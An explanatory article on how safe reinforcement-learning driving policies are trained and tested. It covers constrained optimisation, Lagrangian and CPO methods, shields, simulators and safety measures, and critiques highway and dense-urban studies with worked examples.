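# Testing Safe Reinforcement Learning for Driving in Dense Cities, on Bad Roads and in Unpredictable Traffic

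## Safe reinforcement learning for driving and the parts of a test

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. To apply it to driving, researchers have the program control a simulated car for many thousands of practice drives and adjust it after each batch. Safe RL also requires that harms such as collisions stay below a set limit, or that a separate mechanism block the actions that would cause them. OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of training environments for such methods, in 2019, and gave the example of a car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

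Trial and error on public roads would put people at risk, so nearly all of the learning and most of the testing take place in simulators. Many simulated worlds have only a straight, dry highway, a clear view and other cars that keep to their lanes. A car can do well there without meeting the conditions that make real driving dangerous. Harder tests add dense city streets, slippery or damaged roads, poor visibility and road users who behave unexpectedly.

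### Reward, cost and the limit

A car turning left across oncoming traffic receives an observation and returns an action at each time step, which lasts a fraction of a second. The policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that determines the action from the observation. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025), the observation is a list of numbers: 120 readings of surrounding obstacles, like those from a laser scanner; 12 readings of the edge of the drivable area; the car's speed, heading and steering angle; and the next ten points of its route. Both sets of readings have a range of 50 metres. The action is two numbers between −1 and 1, one for acceleration and one for steering.

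An episode is one drive, which ends when the car reaches the goal, collides or runs out of time. The reward at each step is the distance the car covers along its route, minus penalties for pointing in the wrong direction and for straying from the centre of the lane. The car gains 10 for reaching the goal and loses 5 if the episode ends any other way. Cost is counted separately, with 2 added for each step in which the car hits a vehicle or a pedestrian and 2 for each step off the road. On a 60-metre route, a car that waits for a gap might collect 60 for progress, lose 4 in penalties and gain 10 on arrival, for a reward of 66 and a cost of 0. A car that forces its way through, scrapes an oncoming vehicle for three steps and then reaches the goal could finish with the same reward and a cost of 6.

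A designer could discourage collisions by subtracting a penalty for each one from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody can work out the right penalty from the desired level of safety before training. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may stop the program from learning anything. Suppose, for example, that pushing into smaller gaps earns 8 more units of reward per drive but raises the collision rate from 1 drive in 100 to 3 in 100. With a penalty of 100 per collision, the extra collisions subtract only 2 units per drive on average, so the car still earns more by pushing in. The penalty must exceed 400 before waiting for larger gaps earns more, and the designer learns that figure only after seeing how the car drives.

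The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) avoids the guess by keeping the two counts apart. A Markov decision process describes a task through its states, its actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward. The constrained version, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set it out, adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem is to find the policy π that

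maximises J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]  subject to  C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, E is the average over all the drives the policy might produce, and d is the cost limit, which a person has to choose. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later events count for less. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts 0.37 times as much as one at the start. A policy can therefore meet the discounted limit and still exceed d when collisions are counted without discounting. Ray and colleagues use undiscounted sums for both reward and cost in their evaluation.

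The limit applies to an average over whole drives. If each collision counts as 1 and ends the drive, an undiscounted limit of 0.05 permits one collision in twenty drives, and a policy that always crashes at one junction satisfies the limit if that junction comes up rarely enough. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, consider such whole-episode constraints suitable for quantities like energy consumption, but consider constraints at every decision step indispensable for avoiding accidents. These stricter constraints have to take later steps into account, because a car that is already too close and too fast cannot be made safe within one step.

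### Methods that limit average cost

Lagrangian methods bring the penalty back but let the training process set its size. They replace the constrained problem with a single score, J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), in which the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the current price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between two moves: improve the policy at today's price, then correct the price. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the correction as

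λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + K (C(πₖ) − d))

where k numbers the updates and K sets how fast the price moves. Take a limit of 0.05 collisions per drive, K = 5 and a current price of 2.00. A batch of 200 practice drives contains 24 collisions, an average cost of 0.12. The new price is 2.00 + 5 × (0.12 − 0.05) = 2.35, so the next policy update treats a collision as a loss of 2.35 units of reward where it previously counted 2.00. If the following batch contains only 4 collisions, the average cost is 0.02 and the price falls to 2.35 + 5 × (0.02 − 0.05) = 2.20.

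PPO-Lagrangian combines this rule with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes the Lagrangian approach as dominant among methods that learn without a model of their environment. The approach is known to react late because its penalty weight is a running total of past violations. The weight rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit, and it keeps rising until average violations fall back below the limit. Stooke and colleagues showed that this delay causes a cycle of overshoot and overcorrection. To reduce it, they added two terms from control engineering, one that responds to the present excess and one that responds to its growth. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the weight's update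 rule with a more elaborate controller to reduce the same oscillation.

Strict limits make the penalty weight harder to adjust. Suppose a designer allows one collision in 1,000 drives and the policy performs exactly at that level. About four out of five batches of 200 drives will contain no collision, and after each of them the penalty weight drops slightly, even though the policy is no safer than the limit requires. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with constrained training in interactive traffic, where the safety signal may become sparse and uninformative near the constraint boundary.

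Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced, is designed to keep the policy within the cost limit d at every update. It uses drives with the old policy to estimate the reward and cost of new policies, then picks the one with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is at most d. These estimates are reliable only for policies that behave much like the old one, so CPO searches only within a trust region, the set of policies whose choices of action differ from the old policy's by at most δ on average.

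Achiam and colleagues proved a ceiling on the damage from one such update. The new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε measures how much extra cost the new policy's choices bring, compared with the old policy, in the state where the difference is largest. The ceiling is loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the second term comes to about 14, which offers no protection to someone who wants a limit of 0.05. The authors also derived an update with a strict guarantee but found that its steps would be too small in practice, so CPO approximates it. According to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), errors in the approximation force CPO to take extra steps to recover from violations, and these do not always work.

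CPO has the stronger theory but has not complied better with constraints. On the 18 constrained robot tasks of Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues found that CPO ended training with 59% of the excess cost of an unconstrained learner, compared with 3% for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian gave up more reward to achieve this, earning 24% of what the unconstrained learner earned, while CPO earned 78%.

With either method, a user can expect an average cost near the limit once training has settled, in conditions like those of training. Individual drives can still go terribly wrong. *Saute RL* (2022) reports a simulated car task in which CPO's average cost was 16.75, but the worst 1% of episodes reached 73 or more. The finished policy also contains nothing that checks an action before the car carries it out.

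### Shields

A shield, or safety filter, performs that check. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places it in one of two positions. A shield in front of the policy supplies a list of safe actions, and the policy chooses among them. A shield behind the policy inspects the chosen action and replaces it if it would lead to a violation. Both can operate during and after training, and both should interfere only when an action endangers safety.

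The shield must look far enough ahead, which is difficult, because a car that starts braking at the edge of a cliff can't stop in time. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the environment moves, the car responds, and the car loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. Before training begins, an algorithm finds every state from which the car can avoid losing whatever the environment does. The shield then allows only actions that keep the car in those states.

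In a simplified example, a car travels at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) towards a stationary van 22 metres ahead. It can brake at 7 m/s² and makes a new decision every half second. The policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². After half a second the car would have covered 7.25 metres and reached 15 m/s, and it would need another 16.1 metres to stop. The total of 23.3 metres exceeds the gap, so the shield rejects the action. If the car instead holds its speed, it covers 7 metres and needs another 14 to stop. That total of 21 metres fits within the gap, so the shield allows the action, but the car will have to brake at the next decision.

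Control barrier functions, which Li and colleagues use, enforce safety more gradually. They define a margin h that is positive while the car is safe, such as the gap minus the stopping distance, and let h shrink by at most a fixed fraction of its current value in each step. If that fraction is 10%, a margin of 10 metres can fall to 9 in one step and to 8.1 in the next. The correction starts early and grows stronger as the margin shrinks.

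*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reviews shielding as a way to give RL provable safety. The proof covers the written rules and the model used to compute the shield. That model may be coarse, but Alshiekh and colleagues require it to be conservative, meaning that it must allow for everything the real environment can do. If the road in the example is wet enough to halve the car's braking, the car needs 28 metres to stop from 14 m/s, and it hits the van after taking an action the shield approved. If a designer assumes the worst grip and the worst behaviour from other road users, the car hardly moves. Li and colleagues attribute premature braking and excessive yielding at intersections to filters with fixed, conservative constraints.

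A designer can train a policy with a Lagrangian method and add a shield to it. A test of the combination should count how often the shield intervenes, because a low collision rate may be due to the shield, and the policy itself may have learned little.

### The four parts of a test

A test of a driving policy consists of a simulator, a set of scenarios, the policy and the measures used to score its driving. Changing any of these can change the result, so a collision rate means little without a description of the simulator, scenarios and policy.

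Research in this field often uses four simulators. highway-env simulates box-shaped cars on short, flat layouts such as a motorway, a merge, a roundabout or an intersection. MetaDrive builds road networks from blocks such as curves, ramps and junctions, or recreates recorded scenes, and fills them with traffic. CARLA renders three-dimensional towns with pedestrians, traffic lights and weather, and simulates a car's camera and lidar data. SUMO simulates individual vehicles in road networks as large as a city, with little detail about how each vehicle handles.

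A scenario is a description of a traffic situation, including the road, conditions, road users and course of events. "A cyclist swerves around a parked van" is only an outline. Before a simulator can run it, someone must set the cyclist's speed, the moment of the swerve, the lane width and the state of the road surface, and each different choice gives a different test. Keswani and Bhattacharyya drew their scenarios from recorded traffic in two datasets, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan, taking 5,000 from each for training and 1,000 from each for evaluation. Their Waymo training scenarios contained an average of 85 vehicles and 12 pedestrians each.

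The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and traffic in which a driving system is meant to work. An ODD might include city streets up to 50 km/h, by day, in dry weather or light rain. It specifies where and when the car may drive, but not what other road users do. A scenario adds their behaviour to a place within the ODD. A test supports conclusions about an ODD only to the extent that its scenarios cover it, so tests run only at dry intersections provide no evidence about how the system drives in light rain.

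The policy under test should no longer be learning, unless the test is about learning, and the tester needs to state whether a shield is active. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what happens next. If the car brakes, for example, the gap ahead opens and the car behind has to respond. The tester can instead score the policy against recorded driving, comparing the action it chooses at each recorded moment with what the human driver did. The policy's choice then has no effect on the next moment it is shown.

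Scoring against recordings is easy and needs no simulated traffic, but it hides errors that build up. Suppose a policy steers half a degree away from the direction of the lane and never corrects itself, so that at 14 m/s it drifts sideways by 12 centimetres per second. Each recorded moment puts the car back in the human driver's position, so the score reflects only a tiny disagreement. In a closed loop, the car is 1.2 metres off its line after ten seconds. Recordings can still supply the starting point for a closed-loop test. Keswani and Bhattacharyya replayed theirs in MetaDrive with surrounding vehicles that react to the car under test. Without such reactions, if the car under test brakes earlier than the original did, a recorded driver may run into the back of it, and the simulator counts a collision that a real follower would probably have avoided.

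### Basic measures

Five measures cover most of what driving tests report.

| Measure | Calculation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-free rate | Drives without a collision, divided by all drives | Near misses; a car that never moves can score 100% |
| Cost per episode | Sum of costs in each drive, averaged over drives | Whether a few bad drives or many slight ones produced the total |
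| Route completion | Distance driven, divided by the length of the route | How dangerously the car drove |
| Time to collision (TTC) | Gap to the road user ahead, divided by closing speed | A car that follows too closely at equal speed |
| Deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) | Closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap | Whether the tyres can deliver that much braking |

Cost per episode and collision-free rate may rank policies differently. If every step in contact has a cost of 2, a policy that scrapes a wall for ten steps in one of 100 drives has an average cost of 0.20 and a collision-free rate of 99%. A policy that touches another car for one step in each of ten drives out of 100 has the same average cost but a collision-free rate of 90%. Ray and colleagues also measure the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. This matters when training could hurt someone,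 and less for a policy that has finished learning in simulation.

Time to collision (TTC) and the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) measure danger even when no collision follows. TTC is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speeds. DRAC is the constant braking that would bring the closing speed to zero just as the gap closes. Both describe a single moment, so testers usually report the lowest TTC or the highest DRAC of a drive, or the share of time beyond some threshold. A car at 14 m/s that is 18 metres behind a cyclist at 5 m/s closes at 9 m/s, which gives a TTC of 2 seconds and a DRAC of 81/36 = 2.25 m/s². A car that approaches a stationary lorry at 18 m/s from 36 metres away also has a TTC of 2 seconds, but its DRAC is 324/72 = 4.5 m/s², twice as high. On dry asphalt, where a car can brake at about 8 m/s², both drivers can brake in time. On ice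 the limit is nearer 1 m/s², and both will crash unless they can steer clear.

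## What a highway test shows and what it leaves out

On a simulated highway, all traffic moves in the same direction, and a policy controls little beyond the car's speed and lane. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested several policies on such roads, first in ordinary traffic and then among vehicles that sometimes force their way into the next lane. Policies that looked equally safe in ordinary traffic differed widely in safety when other vehicles cut in.

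### Slow traffic and perfect information

The experiments took place in CARLA, on a two-lane stretch of one of its standard maps and on three-lane and ramp sections that Yan and colleagues built themselves. The ego vehicle (the car the policy controls) could travel at up to 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the other vehicles started at 5 to 6 m/s, which are city speeds. With the study's maximum braking of 6 m/s², a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 75 metres from a motorway speed of 30 m/s. The policy received information about vehicles up to 50 metres away, which is ample at the tested speed but too little to stop for a stationary car at 30 m/s. A drive lasted at most 40 seconds, long enough to cover 400 metres at top speed.

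CARLA supplied the true position, speed and heading of the ego vehicle and of up to four others (those ahead and behind in its own lane and in the next lane), so the policy did not have to detect anything. The only sensor registered collisions. The policy chose among four commands (speed up, hold speed, slow down, change lane), and CARLA's built-in controller carried them out.

Yan and colleagues propose a method that includes a shield. Before each decision, the shield compares the gap to each of the four vehicles with a safe distance, which is the gap the car behind needs to stop in time if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 10 m/s behind a car at 5 m/s, both can brake at 6 m/s², and the ego vehicle takes 0.125 seconds to react. It covers 1.25 metres while reacting and 8.33 while braking, and the car in front covers 2.08 before it stops, so the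 safe distance is 7.5 metres.

These comparisons determine which commands the car may carry out. If the gap ahead is too short, the car must slow down, or change lane if the next lane is free. If the gap behind is too short, it must not slow down. If both gaps are too short and the next lane is occupied, no command restores a safe distance, and the car holds its speed.

A neural network selects a command by estimating how much reward each of the four will bring. If the rule rejects it, a second network selects from the remaining three, and if the rule rejects that one too, a third selects from the last two. The system has eleven networks, one for each possible set of two, three or four commands. On the two-lane road, the reward at each step is the car's speed as a fraction of its desired speed, or zero if a relevant gap is too short. Unlike a CMDP, the method has no cost limit.

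Traffic came in six levels, from A, with 8 vehicles spaced 20 to 30 metres apart, to F, with 44 vehicles spaced 5 to 10 metres apart. On the two-lane road, Yan and colleagues trained every method at level C (24 vehicles, 10 to 20 metres apart) and tested it at all six. Each surrounding vehicle received one of three driving styles at random:

- Aggressive drivers keep a gap of one car length, exceed the speed limit by 30% and change lanes.
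- Normal drivers keep two car lengths, drive 30% below the limit and stay in their lane.
- Cautious drivers keep three car lengths, drive at the limit and change lanes.

Ten people also drove in the same conditions in a virtual-reality simulator. Yan and colleagues plot the average result without giving numbers, and describe the human drivers as moderately to very efficient, with safety that varied between traffic levels. They report that their method stayed nearly collision-free at every level. This is some evidence that the policy can cope with a distribution shift, a difference between training and testing conditions. The shift was mild, since only the number and spacing of the vehicles changed.

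### Ordinary traffic and forced lane changes

For the harder scenarios, Yan and colleagues gave each vehicle in the adjacent lane a small chance of forcing a lane change when the ego vehicle came near. The table compares the results on the two-lane road and also gives results for taking a highway exit ramp in ordinary traffic.

| Method | Two lanes, ordinary: collision-free | Two lanes, forced lane changes: collision-free | Exit ramp, ordinary: collision-free | Exit ramp, ordinary: took the exit |
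|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method with eleven networks | 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 80.2% |
| Safe-action check with added lane rules | 100% | 87.5% | 99.4% | 50.2% |
| Safe-action check | 100% | 38.0% | 99.7% | 42.3% |
| Rule-based driver takes over in danger | 89.1% | 78.1% | 97.8% | 0.1% |
| Lagrangian method | 96.9% | 37.9% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| RL without a safety mechanism | 8.6% | 5.0% | 62.1% | 0.0% |

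The safe-action check is a simple shield that checks commands in order of expected reward and carries out the first one that satisfies the safety rule. In ordinary two-lane traffic it was as safe as the full method, so a tester who ran only that test would have had no reason to prefer either. With forced lane changes, it crashed in 62% of drives, compared with 7.1% for the full method.

In three-lane traffic, the full method's collision rate rose from zero to 13.4% of drives, although its average speed fell only from 7.34 to 6.69 m/s. The collision rate was nearly twice as high as on two lanes, possibly because vehicles can cut in from both sides of a car in the middle lane.

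Even these figures probably understate the danger of a single cut-in. An aggressive driver has a 1 in 9 chance of forcing a lane change and a cautious driver 1 in 27, while a normal driver never does. If the three styles are equally common, about 1 vehicle in 20 cuts in when the ego vehicle comes close. An ego vehicle that comes close to ten vehicles would then meet at least one forced lane change in about 40% of drives. If all the crashes happened in those drives, a collision rate of 7.1% over all drives would mean a crash in about 18% of them. Yan and colleagues do not report how many drives contained a forced lane change. They also do not report how many drives they ran in these scenarios, so readers cannot calculate confidence limits for the rates.

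The policies had also been trained on forced lane changes. Yan and colleagues give separate training results for those scenarios, so the drop from 100% to 92.9% doesn't measure how a policy reacts to behaviour that was missing from its training. Separate training may also explain why some results improved when the traffic became more dangerous. With forced lane changes, the Lagrangian method's collision-free rate rose from 40.0% to 64.2% on the exit ramp, and the rule-based takeover's rate rose from 48.2% to 85.3% where vehicles joined the highway from a ramp. Other drivers cutting in should not make a fixed policy safer, so part of the difference between methods may come from training runs that happened to go well or badly.

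The Lagrangian result is weak evidence about Lagrangian methods in general. The version tested crashed in 60% of ordinary exits, so it probably had not learned the task, but PPO-Lagrangian came close to its cost limit on the robot tasks of Safety Gym.

The exit ramp results also show why a collision-free rate should be reported with a measure of progress. The rule-based takeover avoided collisions in 97.8% of drives but took the exit in only 1 drive in 1,000. The full method had no collisions but missed the exit in about a fifth of its drives.

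Yan and colleagues also claim that their method avoids collisions during training. They first define the measure for this as the fraction of training episodes without a collision, but when they discuss the results they call it the number of training collisions. Only the first definition fits the values on the two-lane road, which are 1.000 for the full method and 0.000 for RL without a safety mechanism. The full method also has a value of 1.000 for training with forced lane changes. If that value is correct, the policy never crashed while it was still trying out random commands, yet the finished policy crashed in 7.1% of drives in the same scenario. Yan and colleagues do not explain this difference. In their conclusion they describe both training and deployment as collision-free, which the results with forced lane changes contradict.

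### What a simple test is good for

When a car hits a cyclist at a wet junction at night, the cause could be poor grip, a missed detection, a wrong prediction of the cyclist's path or a bad decision. In the highway test, the policy receives the position of every nearby vehicle, so a missed detection cannot have caused a crash. That makes it easier to tell which part of a method prevents collisions.

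Yan and colleagues removed the parts of their method one at a time and repeated the two-lane test with forced lane changes. Without the reward scheme, the collision-free rate fell from 92.9% to 87.1%. Without the eleven-network arrangement, it fell to 38.8%, and without a set of rules they call mapping, it fell to 37.7%. One of these rules treats a vehicle close to the lane marking as being in both lanes.

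The same mapping raised the safe-action check from 38.0% to 87.5% without eleven networks. The basic check probably did worse because it assigns each vehicle to a single lane and so reacts too late to one that is crossing the line. The mapping also changes how the car chooses its target lane, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. It suggests that most of the improvement over the basic check came from better hand-written rules about lanes, and that the more elaborate learning system added about 5 percentage points. This comparison would be much harder to interpret in a crowded city scene.

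Researchers have long used tests of this kind to judge a single added component. Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, simulated a three-lane highway on which the policy considered up to six nearby vehicles. They represented each vehicle as a moving point, so it could not skid. They compared two policies that both had a fixed rule about minimum gaps. One also had a neural network that predicted the next few states during training, and this policy received a penalty if any predicted state broke the rule. In 3,000 evaluation runs, the policy with the predictions had clearly fewer collisions, and collisions became more frequent as the number of vehicles rose.

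Moving a point along a lane takes only a few additions per step, so a researcher can run thousands of such drives with little computing power. The researcher can then drop a method that crashes in this setting before testing it with rendered streets, pedestrians and simulated cameras, which take more computing time.

### What the highway leaves out

Several conditions that make city driving dangerous never occur in the test.

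| Missing condition | What the highway test has instead | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing traffic | Vehicles that all travel the same way | Judging a gap in traffic that cuts across the car's path |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Motor vehicles in marked lanes | Road users who are small, slow and free to leave their lane |
| Traffic signals | A road without junctions | Stopping at a red light, and reacting when someone else does not |
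| Occlusion (road users hidden behind other objects) | Data on nearby vehicles whether or not they would be visible | Slowing down because somebody may be behind a parked van |
| Low grip | A constant braking limit of 6 m/s² | Keeping larger gaps on a wet or icy road |
| Sensing errors | True positions and speeds | False, late or missing detections |
| Change during a drive | The same traffic level and driving styles from start to finish | Noticing that conditions have changed and adjusting to them |

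Low grip would make the safety rule unreliable, as it does any shield that assumes dry-road braking. If both cars could brake only half as hard, the safe distance behind the slower car would grow from 7.5 metres to 13.75 metres.

To test this policy on crossing traffic, a designer would have to add a junction to the simulator, change what the policy observes and how its shield works, and then train it again. The current observation includes vehicles ahead and behind in two lanes, but not a cyclist approaching from the side. The safe distance is also measured only along the road.

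### How common the gaps are

Many other studies have the same gaps. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that train or test RL policies in CARLA. CARLA has ten official towns, but most studies use only a few, particularly two with fairly simple street layouts. Many papers test one or two situations, such as a T-junction or a five-lane highway, without pedestrians, irregular roads or conflicting traffic. According to the review, most decision-making systems do not account for pedestrians, bicycles and scooters, and most evaluations keep the weather fixed. During training, CARLA's autopilot, which obeys the traffic rules, often drives the surrounding vehicles.

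The review also criticises idealised simulated cars, which tend to carry out every steering and braking command exactly and so look safer than real cars would be. Several of the systems follow route points supplied by the simulator, so they never learn to navigate from camera or lidar data. The results are also hard to compare because the papers use 95 different evaluation measures between them.

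Delavari and colleagues write of "most" or "many" studies without giving counts, and some of these statements cite only one paper. The review is good evidence that the gaps are widespread, but it doesn't show what share of studies has each one. It also describes exceptions. One study surrounded a T-junction with up to 450 vehicles and pedestrians, and others trained policies in mild weather and tested them in heavy rain. Another placed a pedestrian in the blind spot behind a parked van, though Delavari and colleagues note that it tested only encounters with pedestrians.

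A less obvious gap is low-speed traffic. According to the review, existing benchmarks lack it, but this claim rests on a single lane-changing benchmark from 2021. Slow city driving involves short gaps, repeated stops and people who step out between queuing cars. The vehicles in Yan and colleagues' test do move slowly, and are only 5 to 10 metres apart at the highest traffic level, but nobody on the road parks, turns across traffic or crosses on foot.

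## Dense urban traffic

A car turning left in a city centre may have to find a gap in oncoming traffic, let a pedestrian cross the street it is entering and leave room for a cyclist, all within a few seconds. With more road users, more of these conflicts occur at once and the gaps between vehicles shrink. Parked cars and buildings also hide people until they are close. A policy can respond badly by taking more risks or by hardly moving, so a test has to detect both failures.

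### Smaller gaps and negotiated right of way

Waiting for a clear road works only in light traffic. Suppose a car needs five clear seconds in a row to cross a lane, and in each second a vehicle arrives with probability 0.5. The average wait is then about a minute. If the probability is 0.8, it is about 65 minutes. Human drivers get across anyway by negotiating, as when one edges forward and another slows down to let the first one in. A policy has to judge whether the other driver will yield, which depends partly on how its own car moves.

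*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used these two probabilities to generate lighter and denser traffic in SUMO. Its method predicts what the surrounding vehicles will do, then revises the predictions to account for how those vehicles respond to one another. When the predictions are uncertain, it predicts fewer steps ahead and keeps larger margins. The table gives collision rates from training for a left turn without traffic lights and for a route through two junctions with lights.

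| Method | Left turn, lighter | Left turn, denser | Two junctions, lighter | Two junctions, denser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard RL algorithm | 1% | 8% | 21% | 28% |
| SAC with a Lagrangian constraint | 1% | 5% | 18% | 23% |
| Game-theoretic method | 2% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

In lighter traffic, the left turn barely separates the methods. At the two junctions, denser traffic raised the collision rate of all three.

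In the final test in dense traffic at the two junctions, the game-theoretic method collided in 3% of drives according to the results table, but 1% according to the text. A simple rule-based driver that follows the car ahead also collided in 3%. The learned policy had a clear advantage only on a longer route with a roundabout, several junctions and a highway, where it collided in 5% of drives, compared with 32% for the rule-based driver.

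Hu and colleagues also simulated a left turn in CARLA with 10 to 15 vehicles and with pedestrians crossing the car's path. Ten licensed drivers drove the same scene in a simulator. The game-theoretic policy had the highest success rate and drove more smoothly than the human drivers, but the results appear only in plots. As described, the policy's observation includes the six nearest vehicles but no pedestrians, so it is unclear how the car could yield to them.

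### When every action breaks a constraint

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and a cyclist rides into its path 10 metres ahead. The car must brake at 5 m/s² or more to stop in time. Another car follows 1 metre behind, and its driver needs half a second to react and can then brake at 7 m/s². The follower can avoid a collision only if the car in front brakes at no more than about 3.7 m/s². A vehicle alongside prevents a swerve. No available action satisfies all three constraints, so the policy must choose which collision to risk.

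*BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets up this kind of dilemma at one junction in CARLA. A cyclist runs a red light while one car tailgates the ego vehicle at 1 metre and another drives alongside it. When the ego vehicle comes within 25 metres, the cyclist rushes across in 40% of drives, yields in 30% and hesitates before accelerating in 30%.

Such conflicts also interfere with training. A Lagrangian method adjusts the policy to reduce each cost. Braking harder reduces the cyclist's cost and braking more gently reduces the tailgater's, so the two adjustments can largely cancel out and leave the policy almost unchanged while both costs are too high. In training runs of PPO-Lagrangian, Lian and colleagues found that some pairs of adjustments often pointed in opposing directions.

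Their remedy multiplies each constraint's adjustment by a weight between 0 and 1:

w = σ( ln λ + ρ + 3Δ )

Here σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), λ is the constraint's current multiplier, Δ is the extra danger from the latest action, and ρ is a fixed priority chosen by the designers. They set ρ to 0 for the cyclist, −1.5 for the car alongside and −2 for the car behind. When λ = 1 and Δ = 0, the weights are 0.50, 0.18 and 0.12, respectively. The weights apply only during training.

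| Method | All collisions | With cyclist | With car behind | With car alongside | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 44.0% | 36.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 14.2 |
| CPO | 34.3% | 21.4% | 4.3% | 8.6% | 11.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.0% | 16.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 11.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with GradS | 46.0% | 30.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 12.8 |
| BAP-SRL | 9.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 13.3 |

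PPO-Lagrangian hit fewer cyclists than plain PPO but had more collisions with the car behind, which would be expected if it braked harder. A single collision rate would not show this trade-off. GradS, which was designed for conflicting constraints and picks a non-conflicting direction at random, did worst of all.

The 9% comes from 100 drives at one junction, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 5% to 16%. It is also far above the intended limit. Lian and colleagues score each collision as 50 and appear to limit the average score per drive to 0.1 for each of the three hazards. Without discounting, that would allow one collision per hazard in 500 drives, and even the 2% collision rate with cyclists is ten times that.

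They attribute much of the improvement to the fixed priorities, because collisions doubled to 18% when they gave all three hazards the same value. But that value, −2, also cut the cyclist's starting weight from 0.50 to 0.12, so the extra collisions may have come from weaker protection of the cyclist rather than from the loss of the fixed priorities.

### Hidden pedestrians

Suppose a car reacts within half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². If a pedestrian could step out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, the car must be travelling at no more than about 32 km/h to stop in time. At 5 metres, the limit falls to about 20 km/h. On a street lined with parked cars, a cautious policy has to keep to such speeds even on the many drives when nobody steps out.

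Haritz, Wanke and Liebig (2024), in *Enhancing Safety for Autonomous Agents in Partly Concealed Urban Traffic Environments*, build this assumption into a shield. Wherever a building hides part of a junction, they assume that a stationary car is waiting at the edge of the hidden area and may pull out. If the ego vehicle would have to give way and is nearly too close to stop, the shield brakes at 7 m/s². The tests used a two-dimensional simulator with random road layouts, 30 to 120 cars and 30 to 120 pedestrians.

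A rule-based driver without the shield had a collision score, measured relative to average speed, of 5.0. A driver that simply accelerated to 50 km/h and left everything else to the shield scored 0.13, and a car-following rule with the shield scored 0.09. Two learned policies with the shield scored 0.10 and 0.05. Most of the improvement therefore came from the shield and the information supplied to it. The better learned policy was also 13% slower than the shielded car-following rule. Haritz and colleagues contradict themselves on whether that policy trained with buildings in view, so the result is weak evidence that it can handle hidden areas it did not encounter in training.

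### Meeting the cost limit by hardly moving

A parked car usually has a cost of zero, so it satisfies any cost limit. Training can push a policy towards parking when the limit is impossible to meet while driving. Suppose 3% of drives through a junction end in an unavoidable collision, and the limit is 0.01 collisions per drive. The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty per collision, then rises after every update for as long as the car keeps entering the junction. If a completed drive earns a reward of 66 and a car that never sets off receives −5, staying parked becomes the better choice once the multiplier exceeds about 2,370.

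Designers try to prevent this through the reward. Haritz and colleagues reward speed and penalise a car for standing in a junction. These terms help, but a rising safety penalty can outweigh them, so testers have to report how far and how fast the car drove.

Route completion detects a car that stops permanently, but not one that waits two minutes at every junction and still arrives. A tester can detect these waits by measuring delay, which is the travel time minus the time the same route would take on an empty road. A 400-metre route takes 50 seconds on an empty road at 8 m/s, so a car that takes 170 seconds has a delay of two minutes.

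Lian and colleagues average the time to the goal over successful drives only, which makes a policy that crashes in the difficult drives look better. By those averages, GradS was faster than BAP-SRL, at 15.0 seconds against 16.9, but it crashed in nearly half its drives. A tester can instead report the share of all drives that finish safely within a fixed time.

### Recorded traffic and traffic that reacts

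When a scene comes from a recording, the tester must decide how other road users move once the car under test departs from the original drive. The simplest choice is to replay their recorded movements exactly, but this can cause false rear-end collisions when the car brakes early.

Replay also removes negotiation, which can make a scene too hard or too easy, depending on how closely the policy follows the recorded drive. Suppose an oncoming driver slowed down four seconds into the recording to let the original car turn. A policy that arrives two seconds later finds the gap closed, however clearly it signals its intention, while one that copies the original timing gets the gap and passes the test without negotiating.

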